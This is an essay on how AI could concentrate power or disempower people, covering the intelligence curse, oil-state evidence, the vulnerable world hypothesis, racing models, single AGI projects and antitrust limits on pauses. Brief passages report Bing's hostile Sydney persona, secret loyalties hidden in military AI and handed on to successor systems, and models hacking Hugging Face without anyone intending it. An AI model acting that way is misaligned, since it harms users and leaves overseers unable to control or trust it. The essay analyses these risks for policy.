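States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that rulers extended schooling and political rights largely because they needed skilled workers and motivated recruits. They add that investment in education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. Dictators depend on people too, since soldiers can refuse an order and the public can revolt. AI could provide revenue from company profits, surveillance that detects unrest before it spreads, and weapons that never disobey. It could also draft and interpret laws too complicated for citizens to understand.

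History offers some support for the link between military usefulness and political standing. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites the samurai, who lost their place in Japanese society once conscripted peasants with rifles could defeat the finest swordsmen. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe a much older case. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield until iron let rulers arm much of the population, and power spread more widely. Rifles and iron made ordinary people more useful in war, whereas autonomous weapons would make them less useful.

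Culture depends on people more loosely. Ideas and customs survive by spreading from person to person, so a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear when their community fails. This protection is weak, and many harmful ideologies have spread despite it. It would weaken further if AI systems wrote, recommended and consumed much of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 called itself Sydney and was volatile and sometimes hostile. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The case shows that such a pattern can persist in AI systems, but the harm was slight and people did most of the spreading, so it doesn't show that the pattern can displace human culture.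 There is less evidence for the argument about culture than for the arguments about work and the state.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can work against people as easily as for them. A healthy government can correct a failing market by regulating it, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers could likewise fund lobbying and advertising in favour of doing so, then spend some of the extra profit on more. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the state rather than on employers, and the state no longer needs them.

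All of this can happen without anyone intending it, as people act for ordinary reasons. A company opposes a rule because it would cut profits, a government automates its army because a rival has done so, and someone fond of an AI companion argues that such relationships deserve respect. Those who hold back tend to lose out to those who don't. The argument therefore resembles the objection to Kemp that competition creates risk whatever leaders' motives are. If it is right, neither replacing ambitious leaders nor building perfectly obedient AI would remove the danger.

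*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a loss of influence as an existential catastrophe only if people lose their practical ability to shape and revise what AI systems do and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. Neither delegating a task to AI nor a decade of bad government meets that standard. Views on how likely such an outcome is vary enormously. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, sees an additional 50 per cent chance that a gradual handover to AI will end in human extinction, while Carvalho treats a similar collapse as an unlikely extreme. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress could stall, for instance, if mass unemployment caused so much turmoil that investment stopped. A pause would give people more time, but it would not by itself restore their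 influence.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine compare revenue from AI with revenue from oil. The "resource curse" is the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than similar countries without them. One explanation concerns rentier states, whose governments get most of their revenue from these resources instead of from taxing their citizens. Such a government needs wells, pipelines and ports, but gains little from a better-educated public. Drago and Laine expect an "intelligence curse" to work in the same way. Once governments and companies earn their money from AI that replaces labour, they lose their financial reason to invest in people. For instance, a school could close because nobody gains by funding it, even though most parents would still prefer a human teacher.

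Drago and Laine also say it would be a sign that the curse is taking hold if other rich countries came to rely on taxing AI companies about as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

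To illustrate the incentive, suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue. It is considering a service, such as adult education, that costs 5 units and raises taxable labour output by 10 per cent. If labour taxes supply 80 units of the revenue, the service brings in another 8, and the government gains 3. If AI supplies most of the revenue and labour taxes supply only 10, the service brings in 1, and the government loses 4. The government would break even if labour taxes supplied 50.

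The result depends on how much revenue labour yields, not on labour's share of the total. If AI raised productivity enough for revenue to reach 1,000 units, and labour yielded a tenth of that, the service would bring in 10 and still be worth its cost of 5. This could happen, at least for a while. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies labour's share of income is above the level at which wages would be highest, so technology that reduced the share would raise pay. AI could also make the service cheaper. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy in which AI takes over tasks in both public services and private business, though generally no faster in public services.

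The example's largest omission is elections. A government that loses 4 units on adult education may still win votes by providing it. Ministers may also think it right to educate people, or fear a revolt if they don't. So the example describes a government interested only in revenue, which no real government is. It shows how one reason for serving people could disappear while others remained.

AI could concentrate power in other ways too. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, written for an organisation that gives career advice, Rose Hadshar describes three routes:

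- A small group seizes an institution. It might train military AI systems to obey one official instead of the law, hide a loyalty to itself in systems that an army later uses, or hack them.
- A company or country becomes rich enough to bypass existing institutions, because governments depend on it for revenue or because it outgrows the rest of the world.
- People lose the ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate against it, as a result of secrecy, rapid change, biased AI advisers or personalised persuasion.

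Each route becomes easier when large undertakings no longer need many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Whoever runs such an undertaking has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable, and a workforce of AI systems would remove that need. Hadshar expects the routes to reinforce one another, since wealth buys political influence and a confused public is slower to object. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a deliberate plot, as seizing an institution does, but a state that already ran without its citizens' help would be easier to seize.

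### What oil states can show

Researchers can at least test the comparison with oil, and have argued about it for years. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) objected that earlier studies mostly compared countries with one another, though oil-rich countries may be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. When they instead followed each country over time, they found no sign that dependence on oil and minerals undermined democracy.

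In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) reanalyzed the same data, which begin in 1800. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil wealth has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. They attribute the difference to the 1970s, when governments in developing countries captured oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. Lall (2017) found the same pattern using a better method for handling missing data. *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, which pools the results of earlier studies, also reports a negative link between oil and democracy worldwide, though the link varies considerably between regions and kinds of institution.

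On balance, the political resource curse looks real, but it depends on who collects the money. A country that bought its AI from abroad would resemble an oil producer before the 1970s, when foreign firms took most of the income. Its government would not have easy money to make it neglect its citizens, but it might be poor because it would have fewer wages to tax. Andersen and Ross's finding is also about dictatorships that fail to become democratic, so it is much weaker evidence on whether established democracies would fall.

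Some oil-rich dictators have looked after their people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014, and a single ruler from the 1970s onwards. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Oman's record is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, that most people in states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would help people in an autocracy with advanced AI, because surveillance could expose a revolt early and drones could defeat it. A ruler who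 had bought off the public could also return to repression later.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It has remained a democracy, and its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per resident. Drago and Laine reply that Norway already had a stable democracy and a capable, largely honest civil service when it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but relatively democratic ones did not. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* complicates this reply, because in its pooled results a country's previous political regime mattered less than its wider economic and political institutions. In a more recent case, Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana's huge oil discovery has not transformed its politics as the resource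 curse predicts.

These cases give democracies some reason for hope. But Norway still gets about 70 per cent of its state revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians staff its army, courts and schools. Oil also runs out, which gives even Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them. No oil state has been able to do without human labour, so these cases don't show what would happen in a state that could function without it.

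### Whether the vote would be enough

In a democracy, citizens can vote whether or not they earn an income. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose companies that AI systems would run and people would own. In response to the fear that humans would be disempowered, they point out that humans would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025), in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, model an economy in which the median voter decides how much automation to allow. When wealth is more concentrated than labour, one person, one vote produces less automation than a competitive market would, while one dollar, one vote may produce too much. Greater concentration of wealth widens this gap, as democratic voters restrain automation more and the rich push it further. Using US figures, they find that the choice of political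 system can greatly change labour's share of income. Votes could therefore protect people well, as long as they still counted equally.

In *Automation and Repression*, Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) model a state that acts for the owners of capital and faces a possible revolt by workers. A worker who joins a revolt bears a cost *c* and gains a benefit *b* if it succeeds, while one who stays out earns the wage *w*. If *p* is the chance of success, joining is worthwhile when *pb* − *c* > *w*, or *p* > (*w* + *c*)/*b*. The benefit rises with the total income from capital. With an illustrative wage of 4, cost of 1 and benefit of 10, the worker will join if the chance of success is above 50 per cent. If automation cuts the wage to 2 and raises the benefit to 15, the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

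The state can respond by sharing income or by repressing workers. As automation advances, it takes larger transfers to keep workers from revolting, while repression costs a fixed share of output. Once automation has gone far enough, repression is cheaper, and it then allows still more automation. A country that starts as a democracy also ends up with repression, because capital owners eventually support a coup. Redistribution lasts only if repression is very costly or the threat of revolt is very weak.

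This is a model rather than a forecast, and it divides society into capitalists and workers, although many people in rich countries are a little of both. Past governments have also responded in different ways. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Mexico's rulers used force when miners feared that machines would replace them, whereas American authorities facing the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 found new ways to compensate workers.

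Eibl and Hertog argue that a serious threat of revolt led Oman's rulers to provide welfare, but in the model a stronger threat makes repression more likely, because modest payments can only buy off a weak one. Evidence on which response is more common would help, since AI could change the threat of revolt. If revolt became completely hopeless, rulers would need neither to pay people nor to repress them, and everyone else would depend on the rulers' goodwill.

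People who trust elections can reply that the vote exists to solve this problem. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which comes from earlier work by Acemoglu and James Robinson. Threats of revolt are brief, so rulers can break the promises they make in a crisis once the crowds have gone home. Giving people the vote and constitutional rights makes those promises last. The reply is partly convincing, but so far the vote has only had to last from one crisis to the next, and nobody knows if it would survive once rulers had no further revolt to fear.

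Voters may also not use their votes to protect their incomes. *What is Work For?* (2026) tries to explain why people who would gain materially from redistribution often vote for right-wing populists instead, by examining what work gives people besides pay. 80,000 Hours adds that AI might advance too fast for elections every few years to influence it. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviewed research on why democracies arise and endure, and concluded that mass automation of labour and rising inequality threaten them most. Automated armies and cheaper repression add to the danger. That conclusion rests on existing theories and forecasts of technology, since no democracy has yet gone through automation on this scale.

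Pensioners are perhaps the best evidence that people can hold political power without working. A pensioners' party sat in Slovenia's parliament from 1992 to 2022 and often belonged to the governing coalition, according to The Spectator Australia's *The Tories have become the party of the pensioner* (2024), although attempts to create such parties in Britain have faltered. It would be a mistake to infer too much from the electorate's age, according to The Political Quarterly, because older people disagree with one another and may not vote consistently enough to get policies in their interest. The low inflation of recent decades, for example, mainly suited certain businesses and investors.

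Pensioners get far more from governments than their future taxes would predict. But they live in countries where other people work. Those workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one, and governments still need their taxes. The example shows that votes can protect a group that produces little, but not that they could protect a whole population in that position.

### Spreading ownership

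If people could no longer live on wages, they might live on a share of the income machines produce. *Resolving the automation paradox* warns that democratic governments could become less stable if workers own little of the capital, and gives Norway's sovereign wealth fund as an example of how to avoid this. Widely held shares would also keep people from depending entirely on what the government decides to pay them each year.

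But ownership has not always preserved power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The value of shares also depends on the state's willingness to enforce property rights, and a state that no longer needed its citizens would have less reason to enforce theirs. Spreading ownership therefore works best alongside functioning courts and elections, and could not replace them.

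It would also be hard to achieve. Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which finds that large reductions came from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics, and almost never from a deliberate political choice. Timing therefore matters. *Position* argues that governments should tax AI use now, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. A public fund faces the same deadline, and it could buy shares more cheaply before AI companies earn most of their profits.

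Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and measuring AI's share of the economy separately from that of other capital, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Other countries' decisions limit what any one government can do. A country that gave up some of AI's economic benefits to protect its citizens' influence could fall behind countries that didn't. A national fund or basic income would normally pay only a country's own citizens, and most people live in countries without a leading AI company.

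## The view that some dangers call for more concentrated authority

Spreading power widely can also be dangerous. If a cheap technology let any small group kill millions of people, each person able to use it would add to the risk, and perhaps only a very strong authority could stop them all. A handful of rival companies or states can create a similar problem when each neglects safety for fear that another will finish first. Kemp sees concentrated power as the source of such dangers, but preventing some of them may require it.

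### A discovery anyone could misuse

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed results. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

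Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. In that case, Szilard could not have explained to colleagues why they should keep quiet without spreading the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but students would have guessed why, and the government could never have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from circulation.

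Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. One in a million of the world's 8 billion people is 8,000, and police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would miss eight. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities, but if the weapon were a sufficiently deadly pathogen, just one of those eight people could kill billions.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably solve the gravest problems between states. People have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation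 as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from a disaster of that size, so the hypothesis could be true of technologies that pose no existential risk.

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could be this dangerous, and they call for different kinds of authority.

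| Example | Why disaster follows | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nuclear bombs | Almost anyone can cause mass destruction | Policing that stops attacks in advance, in every country |
| A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | A few states gain by attacking first | An authority able to bind states |
| Much worse global warming | Billions of people gain from slightly harmful acts | Rules that every state enforces, with penalties after the fact |
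| A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Well-meaning people miscalculate | More caution, provided nobody less careful follows |

A bomb that is easy to build is the clearest case against dispersed power. But when a country could gain by striking first, the danger comes from governments, and giving them more control over their own citizens may not help. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and persuade its people.

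Bostrom thinks gentler remedies are inadequate. Halting all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, although it makes sense to discourage some research, such as work on easier ways to enrich uranium. Trying to change people's motives would achieve little. Halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk from an easily made weapon by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would need thousands of willing users or just one.

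That leaves extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck, AI software monitors the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. Watching everyone on Earth would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output. A global institution could restrain states by banning the dangerous weapon and sending inspectors. Under the hypothesis, a single dominant superpower could also restrain them, even without a legitimate claim to that role.

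Governments might not be able to wait until the danger was obvious. A laboratory could publish a result and a blogger could explain a week later how to kill with it, but a surveillance system would take years to build. Decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament, so a clear threat doesn't guarantee quick agreement between states. Governments could build the surveillance system early and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could turn it on.

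Bostrom doesn't conclude that the world should do any of this. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, deliberately says little about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, and holds that the case for them is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier and warned against relying too much on governance. Nobody has a good way to estimate what is left in the urn. But even a modest chance of a black ball gives some reason for stronger controls on the most likely sources, such as biotechnology.

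### How a race erodes safety

Even a few careful developers could cause a disaster if they rushed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

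A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, enmity is full, and both teams know each other's capability. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 0.4, and the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3. The second team would take that risk because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to about 0.2, which gives it a score of 0.7, the most the second team could score even with no precautions.

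In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Capabilities, at full enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | About 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.9, 0.85 and 0.7 | About 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.9 alone | 1 | 0% |

A lone team has no competitors, so it does best by being completely safe. Adding a third team makes things worse only if it is closer to the leader than the second team was. A third team with a capability of 0.6 would change nothing.

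In Armstrong and colleagues' model, reducing the enmity between teams can make the race safer, as can reducing the number of teams. If capabilities vary randomly between 0 and 1, their formulas give an average chance of disaster of 83 per cent for five fully hostile teams. Halving the enmity among the five lowers this to 67 per cent, as does removing three of the teams.

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, which is awkward for people who want developers to disclose more. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, provided that capability matters much more than haste. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

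Several assumptions drive these results:

- Only the first AI matters, so coming second is worth no more than coming last.
- Giving up a unit of safety always buys a unit of speed, though in practice some precautions also make a product more reliable and easier to sell.
- No customer, court or regulator punishes a careless team.
- A team that takes every precaution can be certain of avoiding disaster, which no AI developer can claim today.

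The model also leaves out what the winner does with a successful AI. The lone team scores 1 whether it shares the benefits or rules the world. At full enmity, a losing team scores zero whether a rival succeeds or causes a disaster, so by its own measure it gains nothing when the winner becomes safer. Everybody else might reasonably feel the same about a winner they don't trust. This is a good reason to prefer mergers, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend in most situations, to a contest in which one team defeats the rest, because former rivals who share control of the project also share its success.

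### One AI project or several

The most ambitious way to apply this reasoning would be to merge the leading AI developers. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, examines whether the United States and its allies should merge their projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It compares the effects on racing, the security of the technology and the distribution of power.

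A merger would remove most of the race between Western companies, but the benefit may be smaller than it seems. Regulation could slow the companies down without a merger, and teams inside a single project might still compete. Competition can also encourage safety, since rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

The effect on the race with China is even less certain. Pooling Western computing power might widen the American lead, which would leave more time to pause at a dangerous moment, but China could pool its own resources in reply. Suppose, in the racing model, that two American teams at 0.9 and 0.85 face a Chinese team at 0.7, with full enmity throughout. The leader's safety level is 0.05. If the American teams merge and reach 1, their lead and safety level both rise to 0.3. If China then reaches 0.95, the safety level falls back to 0.05. With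 these illustrative numbers, the merger concentrates power without improving safety once China responds.

It is also hard to judge whether a single project would be more secure than several. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would have the model itself. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew very large, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

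Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate so much power. Companies that compete for customers have a strong incentive to sell their best systems widely and cheaply. A monopoly would lack that incentive, and a rule requiring it to share access would be easier to remove than pressure from rivals. Forethought would change its mind if, for instance, separate projects proved impossible to secure or China could not respond to a merger. It also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many people's estimates, and someone with a higher estimate could reasonably favour a single project.

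Bostrom's urn suggests another argument for merging AGI projects. If some AGI designs are safe and others are not, every extra project is another draw from the urn. If each project had a 10 per cent chance of a fatal mistake, five independent projects would have a 41 per cent chance of at least one. Extra projects would add less risk than this because they wouldn't be fully independent, since companies that use similar methods tend to make similar mistakes. Companies could also learn from one another's failures if those were not fatal. A single project might be slower because of bureaucracy and lost innovation, but people who think AI is advancing too fast would see that as an advantage.

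An international project might avoid a race between blocs. Forethought explored that option in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which includes a draft treaty in the paper *An international project to develop AGI*. Forethought's podcast discussed voting rules for a coalition led by the United States. It also considered treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon, on the model of Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI improved fast enough, the first successful project would become a world government in practice. Its voting rules would then serve as a constitution for everyone, including countries that had never joined.

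Some options fall between one project and many. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share its models with companies that adapted and sold them. Or companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. In July 2026, members of both main US parties proposed giving the Department of Homeland Security the power to shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, they cited an incident in which OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it. The power to shut down a system concentrates authority much less than owning every system would, though an official could still use it selectively. Forethought argues that the difference between a good and a bad version of either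 a single project or several matters more than the number of projects, and the range of possible designs supports this.

### Agreements between rivals

Developers could also stay separate and agree to slow down. Anthropic said in 2026 that it would expect to slow or pause its work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how American competition law could prevent such an agreement. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output, which a joint pause closely resembles.

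A court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The risks from advanced AI are far larger and fall mostly on outsiders, so a court might treat a pause differently. Few company lawyers would want to test this, since a company that loses can owe three times the damages.

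The legal risk of a joint pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement to prosecute, but the companies have little reason to trust each other. A formal contract would be more reliable but legally much riskier. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would fall in between. Notification, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause work, but a prosecutor would also use them to prove that competitors had made a deal.

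*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) pointed out this tension well before any leading developer had proposed a pause. It also affects smaller forms of cooperation. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers directly contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were sharing information about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models. They had a commercial reason to share this information, whereas a pause would cost them money, so legal concerns may not be the only obstacle to a pause.

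Several attempts to change or clarify the law followed in 2026. In February, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on new guidance about cooperation between competitors. In response, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked them to explicitly protect work on AI safety and cybersecurity. In April, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division told a conference that his staff discussed daily how to support American AI without permitting unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

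In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would allow companies to share information about serious AI risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. They could also agree to delay or limit AI development if they first notified the Justice Department in writing, but they would not need its approval. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce those risks. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the risks overall.

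These are real limits, but the bill has a weakness in requiring the Justice Department to keep the companies' notices secret from the public. Some secrecy makes sense if a notice describes how to build a weapon. But without the notices, outsiders would struggle to tell a genuine safety measure from a cartel, or to notice that a pause was too weak. The bill would be easier to defend if it made the existence and length of each pause public and kept the technical details secret.

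Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. By September, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, which may have harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit shows that the legal danger is real, whether or not the accusation has merit.

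Companies then asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a pause that also bound newcomers would protect the leading firms. But the safety argument could still be true, since a company can profit from a measure that the public needs.

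The debate continued in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of competition experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One said that industries had long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred regulation in advance, because major developers had shown that they would not act on safety unprompted. The Chamber is a business lobby and the group was not a representative sample, but its members held a range of political views.

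The cleanest and most persuasive of Felstead's solutions is a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross a specified threshold. Developers could obey it without conspiring. A legislature would set the threshold in public, rather than leaving the terms of a pause to the companies that stood to profit from it. Felstead considers this the least likely option in the near term.

### What concentrated authority costs

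Relying on one authority creates a single point of failure. When several countries govern themselves differently, people can compare the results and copy what works. Bostrom warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology or special interest might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way, so the harm could be permanent.

A sole developer also has no rivals to catch its mistakes. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Nobody can say whether a rival would have spotted the error, but several independent reviewers are more likely to find a flaw than one. If each of three reviewers had an even chance of finding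 it, at least one would do so 87.5 per cent of the time. This assumes that they don't share blind spots and that they can see the work, which secretive companies seldom show one another.

Whoever holds the authority may abuse it. Rose Hadshar fears that military AI could have secret loyalties. She explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that these could outlast the original system if each system passed its loyalty on to the next one it helped build. This would be harder with several competing suppliers, because a government could compare their products, and rivals would have the skill and motive to expose a hidden loyalty.

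The history of nuclear weapons, Bostrom's own example, also gives reason for caution. Szilard and Einstein alerted the American government to the danger of these weapons, and the government responded by building them. When the war ended, many of the scientists wanted international control of atomic energy, but by then they had little influence. A state that learns of a black ball may treat it as a potential weapon before recognizing the threat to humanity, and the secrecy and resources that could contain the technology would also help to develop it.

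Concentrating authority inside one country does not end the competition between countries. Forethought suggests that a single Western project might provoke China to try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where companies make most of the world's advanced chips. Governments that fear losing a race can neglect safety, as companies can, but they can also start a war. Surveillance could create enemies at home too, if people who had never thought of violence came to see the state as a tyranny.

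Careful design could reduce some of these drawbacks. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that works only when several independent parties give permission and that shows officials only what they need for their jobs. But each added veto slows the response, and in his worst cases the authorities would have only hours or days to act. With fewer vetoes, they could act faster against real threats but also against their critics.

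### When concentration would reduce the total risk

The comparison is simple to write down. Suppose that, without concentration, a society faces a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident or attack and a 3 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. If concentration changed these to 10 and 8 per cent, the combined risk would fall from 23 to 18 per cent, treating the two outcomes as mutually exclusive and equally bad. If the chance of tyranny rose to 15 per cent instead, the total would be 25 per cent and the change would be a mistake. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these quantities, but it is possible to say what would have to be true for the total to fall:

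- The danger comes mainly from the number of people or organisations involved, or from the race between them, and would not be just as great in the hands of one.
- The authority covers nearly everyone who matters. A ban that leaves out one capable country may only move the work there.
- Those in charge use their freedom from competition to be careful, and know how to be.
- Courts, legislatures or other outsiders can still discover mistakes, remove the people responsible and take the authority away.
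- No milder measure, such as a common safety standard, would achieve nearly as much.

Controls on made-to-order DNA come closest to meeting these conditions. Bostrom proposes that a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone, so that laboratories don't each own a machine that could help build a pathogen. The danger comes from wide access, the companies would gain little political power, and a government could reopen the market if the rule proved unnecessary. Countries that refused to take part would still leave a serious gap.

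A single AGI project is harder to justify. It could reduce racing among domestic developers, but it would probably exclude China, and a government might not be able to dissolve it once ministries and armies relied on its systems. Worldwide surveillance is even harder to justify while nobody has identified the weapon it would have to stop. That judgement would change if there were a proven, cheap way for one person to start a deadly pandemic, though by then it might be too late to build the surveillance system.

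## The view that power remains widely spread, and what the data show

Sceptics think that fears of concentrated power go beyond the evidence. They argue that large companies often grow because they serve customers well, that AI developers compete hard, and that almost everyone would have a reason to resist a group that tried to take control. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* argues that years of investigation and investment have revealed little lasting market power in AI. The sceptics' view has a good deal of support from data on ordinary markets, but less from data on AI's physical inputs and on governments.

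### Reasons to expect power to stay spread

A company can win a large share of a market through healthy competition, by being cheaper or better. A supermarket chain that runs its warehouses well, for example, can cut prices and draw shoppers from its rivals. Large companies are also easier to regulate in some ways, as the export controls on ASML's machines showed. According to research cited by Akimitsu, computing power is unusually governable because it is easy to detect, count and withhold. But a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show which models its owner is training or how dangerous they are.

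The sceptics' most detailed argument concerns AI models. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two firms dividing the same output. Railways were the classic case, because a second track between the same towns cost about as much as the first and split the traffic. AI looks similar, since training a leading model is very expensive and answering one more question costs very little. There could also be a feedback loop in which users supply data that improves the model, which attracts more users.

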